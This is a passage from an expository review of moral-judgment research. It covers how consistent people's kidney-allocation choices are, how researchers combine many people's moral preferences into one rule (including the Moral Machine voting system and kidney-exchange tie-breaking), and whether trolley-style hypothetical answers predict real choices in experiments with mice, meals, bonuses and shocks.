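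The evidence for shared values is fairly strong, since ratings from one country predicted choices in two others, but it concerns averages, and the model is not meant to predict any single answer. The evidence that the remaining difference is a bias is weaker. The researchers compared a model with a shifted starting point only with one without a shift, so they did not test whether Chinese students give positive moral value to not intervening. The Chinese students also took part on their own computers, while the first British sample was tested in a laboratory.

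It is also unclear whether to call the shift a mistake or a moral principle. The researchers interpret it as a view that wrongly intervening is worse than wrongly failing to intervene. This is close to the action principle that Cushman and colleagues found with paired scenarios and counted as part of people's morality. Response times may show that a preference acts early in a decision, but they cannot show that it is a mistake.

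A good fit to response times does not identify the underlying process either. Zhu, Ruff and colleagues (2026) scanned people's brains while they alternated between moral and perceptual choices about identical stimuli. The same kind of step-by-step model fitted both, but conflict between the two options produced different patterns of brain activity in the two tasks. In some areas, such as the temporoparietal junction, the signals for the two kinds of conflict went in opposite directions.

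This result weakens the cross-cultural study's argument that a specialised moral system is unnecessary if a general-purpose model can explain moral choices. Such a model can fit those choices even if the brain does use a specialised system to make them.

### The same kidney question on ten days

All these methods also assume that people give stable answers. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by inviting people to up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order each time.

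Three of the six pairs were easy, and the other three were meant to divide people. In one of the divisive pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. People chose patient A 53% of the time.

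In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. They went against their own more common choice at most 1% of the time on easy pairs of patients, and 12% to 14% of the time on divisive pairs. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer to a repeated pair.

These figures may make people's answers seem more stable than they are. Nobody can score below 50% on this measure, and someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average. Someone who scores 86% would give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time, and most surveys ask only once.

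Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Taken at face value, a person's judgments in one session were only slightly more similar to their own in another session than to other people's.

Part of that result comes from the method. When the researchers simulated answers that followed a strict priority rule without error, models fitted to different sessions agreed only 89% of the time, because one session has too few choices to pin down the rule. The comparison between strangers also used all of each person's sessions, which should have made those models more accurate and more alike. The researchers infer that people change how they decide from one session to the next, but someone who kept one rule and sometimes misapplied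 it would also fall short of 89%.

### Slips, close calls and second thoughts

Carelessness does not seem to explain the reversals. In the larger study, participants had to confirm every choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds for the pair described above, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. The amount of information was not the cause either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features and people were 99% stable on it.

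Reversals were most common when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals. On the divisive pairs, the correlation between the difference in totals and the stability of answers was 0.43. Some of this correlation comes from the fitting, because the repeated answers helped determine the weights, and a person who keeps switching will get weights that give the two patients similar totals. Even so, both the correlation and the slower responses suggest that people waver when a decision is close.

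The weights people give to different features are hard to estimate because close calls reveal the most about those weights but also get the least reliable answers. Choosing between rival rules is easier in this respect, because a researcher can look for pairs of options where both rules give clear but opposite predictions.

Asking people the same questions twice helps to show whether a formula mispredicts their answers because they are inconsistent or because the formula is wrong. Hoffman had two judges estimate people's intelligence from a set of scores, then repeat the task several days later. The first judge's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88, and a weighted sum of the scores correlated with the ratings at 0.95, which left nothing for a more complicated formula to explain. For the second judge, about 18% of the variation remained unexplained after Hoffman allowed for inconsistency,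 so that judge was probably doing something other than adding up scores. Repeating questions takes more effort from participants, however. Only 29 of the 82 people whom Boerstler and colleagues recruited for their larger study answered all 600 questions, and those who stay to the end may be more consistent than those who drop out.

Repetition is less useful if something biases the answers in the same direction each time, as the order of the scenarios can. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups scenarios about means and side effects, actions and omissions, and moral luck. The order affected all three groups to a similar degree. It also substantially changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

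*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) found that philosophers were no less susceptible than other academics to the effects of order and wording. Making some participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the scenario did not reduce these effects. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects.

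I suggested earlier that researchers could distinguish a principle from a bias by showing people the rule and asking whether they accept it. The finding about endorsed principles matters most here because it means their answers may depend on which cases they have just seen. Randomizing the order of the cases cancels out this effect in a group's average, but to learn one person's principle, a researcher would have to ask that person more than once, after different cases.

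People may also change their answers because they have learned something. *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (Kusev, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which participants chose which of two groups of hostages to save. Each group appeared as a picture of a die with small figures of people inside its spots. For 30 trials, both groups had the same number of people, and the computer marked choices as "correct" according to an arbitrary rule, such as picking the die with fewer spots. Participants learned the rule and kept following it after the feedback stopped.

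In the second experiment, one group then became larger than the other. When the taught rule favoured the smaller group, participants saved the larger one in about two thirds of their choices, compared with 85% to 89% for those who had received no feedback. Learning a meaningless rule for at most half an hour had therefore made participants less likely to save the larger group. Kusev and colleagues emphasise that most choices returned to saving more people. But the better someone had learned the conflicting rule, the less often they saved the larger group, which suggests that some participants held on to it. They may have done so because they thought the experimenter wanted them to, not because they thought the rule was morally right.

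Learning of this kind is unlikely to explain the kidney reversals, because nobody told those participants which answers were correct. They could still have changed their minds by thinking about the cases between sessions. If so, their answers should switch to the other patient and stay there, whereas an undecided person's answers should keep going back and forth. In any study with enough sessions, researchers should check for this before averaging a person's answers, because averaging across a change of mind wouldn't accurately describe either the old view or the new one.

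### Letting people flip a coin

Letting people express indecision is a more direct way to detect it. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues gave two groups the same 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient. The 62 in the other could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers (30%). A model fitted to the first group's answers would treat every answer as a preference.

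The comparison also shows that undecided people do not choose at random when they have to choose. In the group that could flip a coin, 62% of answers favoured the more popular patient, 8% favoured the less popular one, and the rest chose the coin. If the coin-flippers had been forced to choose and had split evenly, the more popular patient would have received 77% of the answers. In the group without the coin, that patient received 83%. The two groups consisted of different people, but if they were otherwise alike, about 71% of the undecided answers must have gone to the more popular patient. Many people who would rather flip a coin therefore seem to have a weak preference that appears only when they have to choose.

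The best design would probably ask people to choose twice, first with the coin available and then without it. That would show how strong a preference is as well as its direction. It would also help interpret the reversals Boerstler and colleagues found, because someone who chooses the coin every time they see a pair is consistent, but a forced choice would make them look unstable.

Indecision is harder to predict than choice. Dickerson and colleagues trained several kinds of model on decisions about which patient should get a kidney. A decision tree predicted 78% of held-out answers when people had to pick a patient, but 64% when they could also flip a coin. Some decline is natural with three possible answers instead of two. The language models they trained on the same data learned to predict coin flips, but more than 60% of those predictions were wrong, and the models missed over three quarters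 of the coin flips people chose.

People can also choose a coin flip for different reasons. Dickerson and colleagues tested other wordings on language models, including "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Human participants could have any of these reasons. Someone who thinks both patients have an equal claim may be applying a principle of equal treatment, which supports flipping a coin, while someone who wants more information has not yet reached a judgment. If the coin flip is the only alternative to choosing a patient, both people will select it, and the researcher again can't tell from the choice which reason was behind it.

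## Combining many people's principles into one rule

Even people who never change their answers can follow different principles from one another. These differences matter when a decision is shared, such as which patient should get a hospital's only available kidney. Such decisions require combining people's principles into a single rule, which researchers call aggregation. Most of their methods for doing this come from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' votes, preferences or judgments into collective decisions.

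### Averaging 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed a procedure with four steps:

1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model of each voter's preferences to their answers.
3. Combine all these models into one summary model.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the summary model to work out how the voters would rank the available options, and apply a voting rule to the rankings.

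"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" models each person's preferences and combines the models into one summary model. It used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, about 14 each. The summary model is needed because a car with failed brakes would not have time to run 1.3 million separate models. The system is intended as a last resort, for accidents that a car cannot avoid and the law does not settle.

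Each voter's model is a weighted sum of 23 features, such as the number of girls in a group and whether the group is crossing illegally. The model then adds random noise to the value of each option. The noise follows a bell curve of the same width for every voter and every option. The probability that a voter prefers option A to option B is

P(A over B) = Φ(*v*A − *v*B)

where Φ is an S-shaped curve much like the softmax rule. A lead of 1 gives A an 84% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 98%. To build the summary model, Noothigattu and colleagues simply averaged the voters' weights.

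Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. But the researchers proved that, in the summary model, the option with the highest average value wins or ties for first under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option lose because it gained support. The car therefore only has to add up the weights for each option and compare the totals.

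They also proved that the winner stays the same when losing options drop out, under at least some common rules. One of these is the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. The Borda count doesn't guarantee this with ordinary voters. Suppose half of them rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. Then x wins. If u and v become unavailable, y wins, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y.

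These proofs apply to the summary model, which treats disagreement between voters as noise around one average voter. As a result, it can pick the option that most voters like less. In an invented example, three of five voters value option A 2 points more than option B, and the other two value B 4 points more than A. According to their individual models, A should get 59% of the votes. But A's average lead is (3 × 2 − 2 × 4) / 5 = −0.4, so the summary model picks B and predicts only 34% for A. The same thing can happen when developers train AI systems on human feedback, because the usual methods compress people's differing preferences into a single score (Halpern, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

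Noothigattu and colleagues checked how often the summary changes the result. In 3,000 test dilemmas, they compared the summary model's choice with the Borda winner among rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten, so conflicts like the one between the five voters seem to be rare in these data. However, the test compares models with other models, so it does not measure how well the system predicts real people's choices.

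The individual models are probably the weaker part. In a simulation with 20 voters, 20 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted models led to the same winner as the voters' true preferences only 74.6% of the time. Moral Machine visitors gave half as many answers about slightly more features. More voters help because some of the errors cancel out. Pooling information across people, as Kim and colleagues did, also helps.

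### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some patients have a friend or relative who would give them a kidney but is medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, these patients swap donors. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The type A patient can swap with either of the others but not both. Either swap gives two people a kidney, so the exchange can't choose between the two type B patients by counting transplants and needs another criterion.

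*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public opinion to break such ties. The researchers first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to name four features that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, came up 53 and 5 times, and general health 44 and 9 times. The researchers kept only these three features. The next, having dependents, came up 18 and 5 times. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its total. An open-ended question also misses features that people would endorse if someone suggested them.

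The researchers then gave each feature two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This makes eight types of patient. Another 289 people chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs.

To turn the choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each type of patient a score *p*:

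P(choose A over B) = *p*A / (*p*A + *p*B)

This is the softmax rule with exp(*v*) written as *p*. The table shows how often people chose each type and the score the model gave it.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
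| 30 | frequent | cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The exchange's computer program first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney. If several sets of swaps reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. Nobody in the survey had compared, say, two young patients with three old ones, so Freedman and colleagues thought it would be wrong to let the scores reduce the number of transplants.

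They tested the program in 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. About 62% of patients found a match whether or not the program used the scores. Every type of patient had roughly that chance without the scores, but when the program used them, it matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Ties come up often enough that using public opinion to break them makes a large difference to individual patients.

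Nearly all the difference was among pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs did about equally well under both programs. The people who lose under this policy are therefore old or ill patients who already had poor chances because of blood type. The survey participants chose between two patients for one kidney, so they never saw this consequence.

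Noothigattu and colleagues criticise the scores for treating the probability of being chosen as a measure of benefit. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the young patient gets nine times the score, but saving that patient is not nine times as valuable. The criticism is correct, and the flaw could change a decision. The top and bottom types have a combined score of 1.003, compared with 0.339 for the second and third, so the program would save the top and bottom types.

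Freedman and colleagues had the same worry, so they tried scores that kept the order but fell in tiny equal steps from 1 to 0.993. These scores would favour the second and third types, by 1.997 to 1.993. In the simulations, the change barely affected how often each type found a match. Mistakes in the size of the scores therefore do little harm as long as the order is right and the scores only break ties. Such mistakes would matter much more if an exchange used the scores to weigh one young patient against two old ones.

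### Majorities that contradict each other

A committee could also vote on principles directly. Suppose a hospital gives a patient priority if and only if the patient meets two conditions: the need is urgent (A), and the new kidney would last long enough to justify the operation (B). Three doctors judge the same patient:

| | Condition A | Condition B | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | yes | yes | yes |
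| Doctor 2 | yes | no | no |
| Doctor 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each doctor applies the rule correctly, yet most accept A, most accept B, and most reject the priority that follows from A and B. This happens because only Doctor 1 belongs to both the majority for A and the majority for B. The same could happen if A and B were moral claims, such as "age should count" and "past drinking should count".

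*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces the modern discussion to a 1986 article about courts by Kornhauser and Sager, and mentions earlier versions from 1922 and 1952. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit describe two ways for a group to decide. In a premise-driven procedure, the doctors vote on A and B and then apply the rule to determine priority, so the patient gets priority. In a conclusion-driven procedure, they vote only on priority, so the patient does not get it.

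A cleverer voting method cannot remove the conflict. List and Pettit prove that no method can meet all of these requirements:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual judgments.
- It gives every member the same influence.
- It decides every question in the same way, looking only at members' answers to that question.
- The group's answers are always complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

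Any group therefore has to give something up. It could require more than a simple majority. With three questions, a threshold of more than two thirds rules out contradictions, but the three doctors would then reach no decision about A, B or priority. The group could also talk until its members can be placed in a row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. Majority voting is then consistent, and if the number of members is odd, the result always matches the judgments of the person in the middle. The three doctors can't form such a row, because Doctor 1 would have to stand at one end on the question of priority, and then the answers on either A or B would be out of order.

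The premise-driven procedure gives up the requirement to decide every question in the same way. In return, the hospital can tell patients which conditions they met and apply the same reasons to the next patient. But the procedure can produce a decision that nobody supports. List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the device works and the cost is bearable. Each doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But every condition has a two-to-one majority, so the procedure approves the sacrifice anyway. A group that votes on premises should probably at least check whether any member supports the resulting decision before acting on it.

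Averaging people's weights is a bit like voting on premises, while asking them about every case is like voting on conclusions. The five invented voters disagreed with their own average for a similar reason. The 98.2% agreement in the Moral Machine data is encouraging because it suggests the two approaches usually lead to the same decision there.

### What happens to minorities

Averaging people's principles can leave a minority with less influence than its size would suggest. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a population of two groups, with everyone in each group agreeing with one another. This simplification makes the effect of averaging easy to see, though they did not think real groups are so uniform.

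Suppose 70% of people care only about how many years of life a kidney patient would gain, and 30% care only about how long the patient has waited. We can draw each group's weights as an arrow on a graph with one axis for each feature. The arrows are at right angles, and the average arrow has a weight of 0.7 on years gained and 0.3 on waiting. It points 23.2 degrees away from the majority's arrow. If differences between patients are equally likely to point in any direction, then

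share of disputed cases the minority wins = (angle from majority to average) / (angle from majority to minority)

The minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26%, of the disputes, although it makes up 30% of the population. The shortfall grows as the groups disagree more often. The minority would win 28% of the disputes if the groups disagreed on a third of all cases, but only 13% if they disagreed on five sixths.

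Averaging is still better for this minority than a majority vote on each case, which would make it lose every dispute. It is also better for them than taking the median weight for each feature, an alternative that Feffer and colleagues consider. A hospital could instead pick one person at random for each decision and use that person's weights. This method, called random dictatorship, would give the minority exactly its share, letting it decide 30% of disputed cases. But a patient who was denied a kidney because of a random draw might reasonably object, and the economists who first studied the method called it unattractive because it leaves so much to chance.

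Designers could also state what they want the combined weights to achieve and search for weights that do it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows how to do this efficiently for weighted-sum models and applies the method to people's real preferences about kidneys, food donations and trolley problems. The goals can go beyond maximizing total welfare. With this approach, designers decide explicitly how to treat minorities, whereas averaging settles the question without anyone having to think about it.

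### Comparing the strength of people's views

Averaging also requires a weight of 2 to mean the same thing for everybody. If Maria always picks the patient with the higher total, multiplying all her weights by ten changes none of her choices, but it gives her ten times as much influence on the average.

In the model of Noothigattu and colleagues, as in the earlier choice models, a person who answers less consistently gets smaller weights. Someone who mechanically saves the larger group may therefore count for more than someone who finds the decision agonising. With 14 answers and 23 weights, some set of weights will usually match every answer a visitor gives. Scaling those weights up only improves the fit, so the answers put no upper limit on how strongly the visitor seems to care.

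The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that comparing the strength of different people's preferences was meaningless. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, he proved that no method based only on people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy five plausible conditions at once. Amartya Sen later showed that the problem can be solved if we can compare people's welfare. A group could then choose, for instance, the option with the highest total welfare or the one that is best for whoever is worst off.

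A hospital can compare the years of life that two patients would gain, but there is no similar measure of how deeply two survey participants care about age. The simplest remedy is to scale everyone's weights to the same overall size, as Feffer and colleagues do. This gives everyone an equal say, much as an election does, which seems reasonable for a public rule, though it does not show who cares more.

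### Answering strategically

People who know how a researcher will use their answers may have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with two groups, the majority could pretend to dislike patients who have waited a long time. If it reports a weight of 0.90 on years gained and −0.43 on waiting, the average weight on waiting becomes 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, which is about zero. The combined rule then depends only on years gained, as the majority wanted.

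The minority can exaggerate too, but Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority gets its way in every case whenever there is a stable outcome, meaning one in which neither group could do better by changing its report. If the groups are similar in size and want nearly opposite things, there is no stable outcome, and each group always has a reason to change its report. People can also gain by misreporting when they vote on premises. Doctor 2, who opposes priority, could block it by falsely denying that the need is urgent.

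The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a voting rule always picks a single winner and can pick any of three or more options, either one person dictates the result or someone will sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. The theorem doesn't apply to random dictatorship, because that rule uses chance. Nobody gains by lying under it, since their answers might decide the case alone.

In practice, strategic voters need to know what others want and be able to work out which false answer would help them most. The encyclopedia notes that people often lack both the knowledge and the ability. Visitors to the Moral Machine also chose between pictures, could not enter weights directly, and had little reason to think that any car would follow their advice, so strategic answers are unlikely to explain the existing data. The risk would be greater if a hospital announced that it would use a survey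 to set its priorities, because patient groups could then coordinate their members' answers.

### Who gets asked

Most of the people who answered these surveys would not be affected by the resulting rules. Freedman and colleagues say that their participants may not represent the general public, and that a real exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons. Their participants may not have known, for example, how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's life expectancy.

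Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project that consulted the people involved. 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, needed a rule for distributing donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

However, people affected by a decision may favour themselves when asked about it. Rawls excluded judges who stood to gain from the verdict, and a 70-year-old kidney patient has an interest in how much age counts. Someone also has to decide how many votes patients should get compared with surgeons or taxpayers, because no aggregation method can settle that.

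Researchers could find out fairly easily whether it matters whose answers a kidney exchange uses to break ties. In the simulations, the order of the eight patient types accounted for nearly all of the effect, so they could ask patients, surgeons and the public separately and compare the three orders. If the orders match, the choice of group makes little difference. If patients and the public disagree about, say, heavy drinkers, the exchange would know to discuss that question before putting any weights into its program.

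## Whether laboratory principles hold in real decisions

A kidney exchange that ranks patients by survey answers assumes that people would rank real patients the same way. This is an assumption about external validity, the degree to which an experimental result holds for other people, situations and stakes.

For a principle to carry over, people must notice the same features in the real situation, give them roughly the same relative weights, and have no new reason strong enough to outweigh them. A small addition to the softmax rule shows how this can fail. Let *L* be the lead that the laboratory weights give option A over option B. In a real decision,

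P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*k* × *L* + *c*)))

Here *k* is how strongly the laboratory weights influence the choice, and *c* stands for everything the experiment left out, such as something the person choosing would lose. In the laboratory, *k* is 1 and *c* is 0, so a lead of 1 gives A the usual 73% chance. If *c* is −1 in real life and *k* is still 1, the chance falls to 50%, although the weights are the same. If *k* is 0, the laboratory weights have no influence.

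If *c* is the same for everybody, a survey gets the average wrong but still shows who is more likely to choose A. A survey can also get the average exactly right without helping to predict what any individual will do. Suppose 80 out of 100 people say they would redirect a trolley, and 80 of the same 100 later do. If those who redirect it include 64 of the 80 who said yes and 16 of the 20 who said no, both groups acted at the same rate of 80%.

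### An arm in a train door

*Pulling the Lever in a Subway Problem* (Kaufman, 2026) describes a real decision on a Boston subway train. As the train left a station, a man shouted that his arm was caught in the door. Several passengers, including Kaufman, shouted for someone to pull the emergency brake, but nobody did. Kaufman then went to the back of the car and pulled it.

The worst outcome of doing nothing was a badly and perhaps permanently injured arm. Acting meant an hour's delay for about 25,000 people, which Kaufman later converted into 4.3 years of waking life. Kaufman now thinks the arm probably wasn't caught in the door.

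Readers of a trolley story know what each option will do, have no other options, and can take their time deciding about strangers they will never meet. Kaufman had to guess the outcome before the train reached the end of the platform. There was also a third option, since the man could probably have freed himself sooner by letting go of his bag. Other passengers were watching, and Kaufman explained the decision on Reddit afterwards. In other real decisions, the person in danger may be a friend or relative, which changed participants' answers in the experiment by Tassy and colleagues.

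*Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* distinguishes experimental realism, which a study has if participants find the situation engaging and take it seriously, from mundane realism, which it has if the situation resembles everyday life. Trolley stories have little of either. Vives and Caspar (2025), in *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts*, argue that researchers have generally put experimental control ahead of external validity. Experimenters can make even a strange situation feel serious by giving it real consequences.

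### One mouse or five

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) compared students' judgments about hypothetical dilemmas with their choices in a laboratory dilemma involving mice. The 208 students first rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone for the greater good in ten hypothetical dilemmas. One to two weeks later, each student came to the laboratory alone and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding a single mouse and the other five. The experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse.

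Fifteen students did not turn up and one opted out after seeing the cages, so 192 faced the choice. No mouse received a shock, whatever the students did. Another 83 students from the same pool read a description of the situation and said whether they would press the button.

Of the students in front of the cages, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of the hypothetical group who said they would. The procedure may explain some of this gap. Earlier cases can influence answers to later ones, and the hypothetical group answered right after the ten dilemmas, while the other students waited at least a week.

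Responses to the ten dilemmas also predicted the hypothetical choice better than the real one. Each extra point of approval for sacrifice, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14 in the hypothetical version and by 1.35 in the real one. For a typical student, the probability of pressing would rise from 66% to about 81% in the hypothetical version and from 84% to about 88% in the real one. Only the effect in the hypothetical version was statistically significant. Empathy, psychopathic traits and enjoyment of difficult thinking did not predict the real choice either, although students with stronger psychopathic traits approved more of sacrifice in the ten dilemmas.

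The hypothetical answers did predict how students experienced the real decision. With each extra point of approval, students reported 0.6 points less doubt and 0.7 points less discomfort on seven-point scales, and those who pressed the button did so 1.4 seconds sooner.

It is less clear whether the students believed the shocks were real. They said afterwards that they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come, but they had just learned that there wasn't one, and hindsight may have raised this figure. Leaving out the 12 who said they had been completely certain there would be no shock did not change the results. Doubt doesn't change which option does less harm. A student who thought there was a 45% chance that the shock was real could expect 2.25 mice to receive it if they did nothing and 0.45 if they pressed the button. But doubt made the stakes lower than the experiment's description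 suggests.

Some of the 16% who did nothing may not have been following a principle. A student who couldn't decide within 20 seconds would have counted as refusing to harm the single mouse. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises the habit of labelling "do something" answers utilitarian and "do nothing" answers deontological.

### What the mouse experiment can support

Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the two effects differ. They tested the difference directly and found that it was not significant. The published effects are 0.76 and 0.30 on a logarithmic scale, and their test statistics imply standard errors of about 0.35 and 0.36. The difference of 0.46 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.50, so chance could easily have produced it.

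Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this point in a reply to their critics. They had designed the experiment to test whether hypothetical answers predict real behaviour, not whether those answers predict hypothetical choices better. They maintained that it gave good evidence of no link with real behaviour. That conclusion is reasonable for a strong link, since the experiment had a 97% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the hypothetical group, but the experiment could easily have missed a weak link.

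Plunkett and Greene (2019) found marginally significant evidence of such a link in the same data. The students had rated both sacrificing the one and refusing to, and Plunkett and Greene subtracted the second rating from the first. Bostyn and Roets objected that a difference score loses information, such as whether a student finds both options acceptable or neither.

Plunkett and Greene also argued that trolley dilemmas are meant to reveal psychological processes, such as those that lead the same person to answer the switch and footbridge cases differently, rather than to sort people into types. If real stakes made people 18 points more willing to act in both cases of a minimal pair, the difference between the cases would stay the same. The principle would then carry over to real decisions, even though a survey would underestimate the average willingness to act in each case.

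Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) also defended hypothetical cases, arguing that although few people ever have to make such decisions, many judge those who do, and the cases can help explain these judgments.

### Lost meals and lost bonuses

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, replied that they had already run trolley experiments with real consequences, and with people instead of mice. In one, five children in a Ugandan orphanage would each lose a meal unless the participant clicked a switch, in which case one other child would lose a meal. Their results went in the opposite direction to the mouse experiment:

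| Who would be harmed | Participants | Said they would intervene | Intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice (shock) | students | 66% | 84% |
| Children (lost meal) | British | 91% | 80% |
| Children (lost meal) | Chinese | 73% | 49% |

No single correction would therefore turn hypothetical answers into forecasts of real ones, because it would have to be positive for the mice and negative for the meals. The hypothetical version correctly predicted that the British participants would intervene more often than the Chinese participants, but it understated the gap, which was 18 points rather than the 31 in the real version.

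Bostyn and Roets think the results differed because their experiment involved inflicting harm, while the other involved taking away a benefit. The children would not have received any extra meals without the experiment, and the decision would affect them weeks later, on another continent. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their victims and participants, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

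Colman and colleagues also objected that students in the mouse experiment said only what they would do, not what they thought was morally right. In another experiment with the Ugandan meals, Colman and colleagues collected both judgments and actions. As in other trolley studies, more participants thought it permissible to save the five by clicking a switch than by dragging a photo of the single child into the path of the threat. But the proportions who actually did each did not differ significantly. This does not prove that the proportions were equal, but it is a reason not to assume that a principle affects actions as much as it affects judgments. Participants' judgments were still related to their actions.

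Their other complaint was about deception. Participants who learn that psychologists mislead people may stop believing them, and this suspicion can last for months. Bostyn and Roets replied that shocking the mice for real would not have made the students less suspicious, because the students decided before they could see what happened. This is correct for their own experiment but does not address the effect on later ones.

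In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) avoided deception by putting money at stake. The 301 participants saw trolley tracks with bags on them, and each bag represented another participant's $1 bonus. They decided whether to pull a lever in 15 scenarios with different numbers of bags on the two tracks, and one randomly chosen scenario determined who lost their bonus. Four to five years earlier, all 301 had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas with lives at stake.

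People whose old answers had always minimised deaths were 13 percentage points more likely than others to minimise lost bonuses every time. Given how many years had passed, this is good evidence of a link between hypothetical and real choices, though the link was weaker in some of Dickinson's other comparisons. Personality mostly did not predict the real choices, as with the mice. Participants were also reluctant to pull the lever when both tracks held the same number of bags, so they seem to have followed something like the action principle from the paired scenarios, even with real money at stake.

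### Real shocks, twice

Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, again used electric shocks, this time real ones on people. Their two studies had 794 participants. Each participant first answered traditional dilemmas and came to the laboratory two weeks later, Bostyn writes in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. Three people working with the researchers sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third.

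The paper reports that the hypothetical answers "moderately" predicted the real choices, while Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest". The evidence now favours some link over none. The first study also varied how close participants had to get to the person they harmed, which is relevant to the contact principle from the paired scenarios. The second varied the gender of the people at risk. Neither factor significantly affected the choices.

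After watching the shocks, the participants faced the same choice again with the same people. About a third of the participants changed their choice, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. The table shows how many shocks each combination of choices would cause.

| First choice | Second choice | Each person in the pair | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| redirect | redirect | 0 | 2 | 2 |
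| redirect | do nothing | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| do nothing | redirect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| do nothing | do nothing | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Someone who redirected the first shock and let the second happen caused one more shock than necessary, but ensured that nobody received two. A choice model fitted only to the first round could not have predicted this, because nobody had yet been shocked. The same problem would affect a kidney policy based on choices between single pairs of patients if people cared about who had missed out last time.

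Most participants repeated their first choice, yet Bostyn writes that knowing it did not help the researchers predict the second. These statements can both be true. If 78% of people take the more popular option in each round, regardless of what they did before, then about 34% (2 × 0.78 × 0.22) will switch and the rest will repeat their choice. A real choice made minutes earlier did not predict the second one very accurately, so it would be unfair to expect answers from two weeks earlier to do so.

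The experimenters had kept the numbers simple, but participants gave many reasons that don't appear in trolley stories. Some thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other, and others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim.

### Games and everyday generosity

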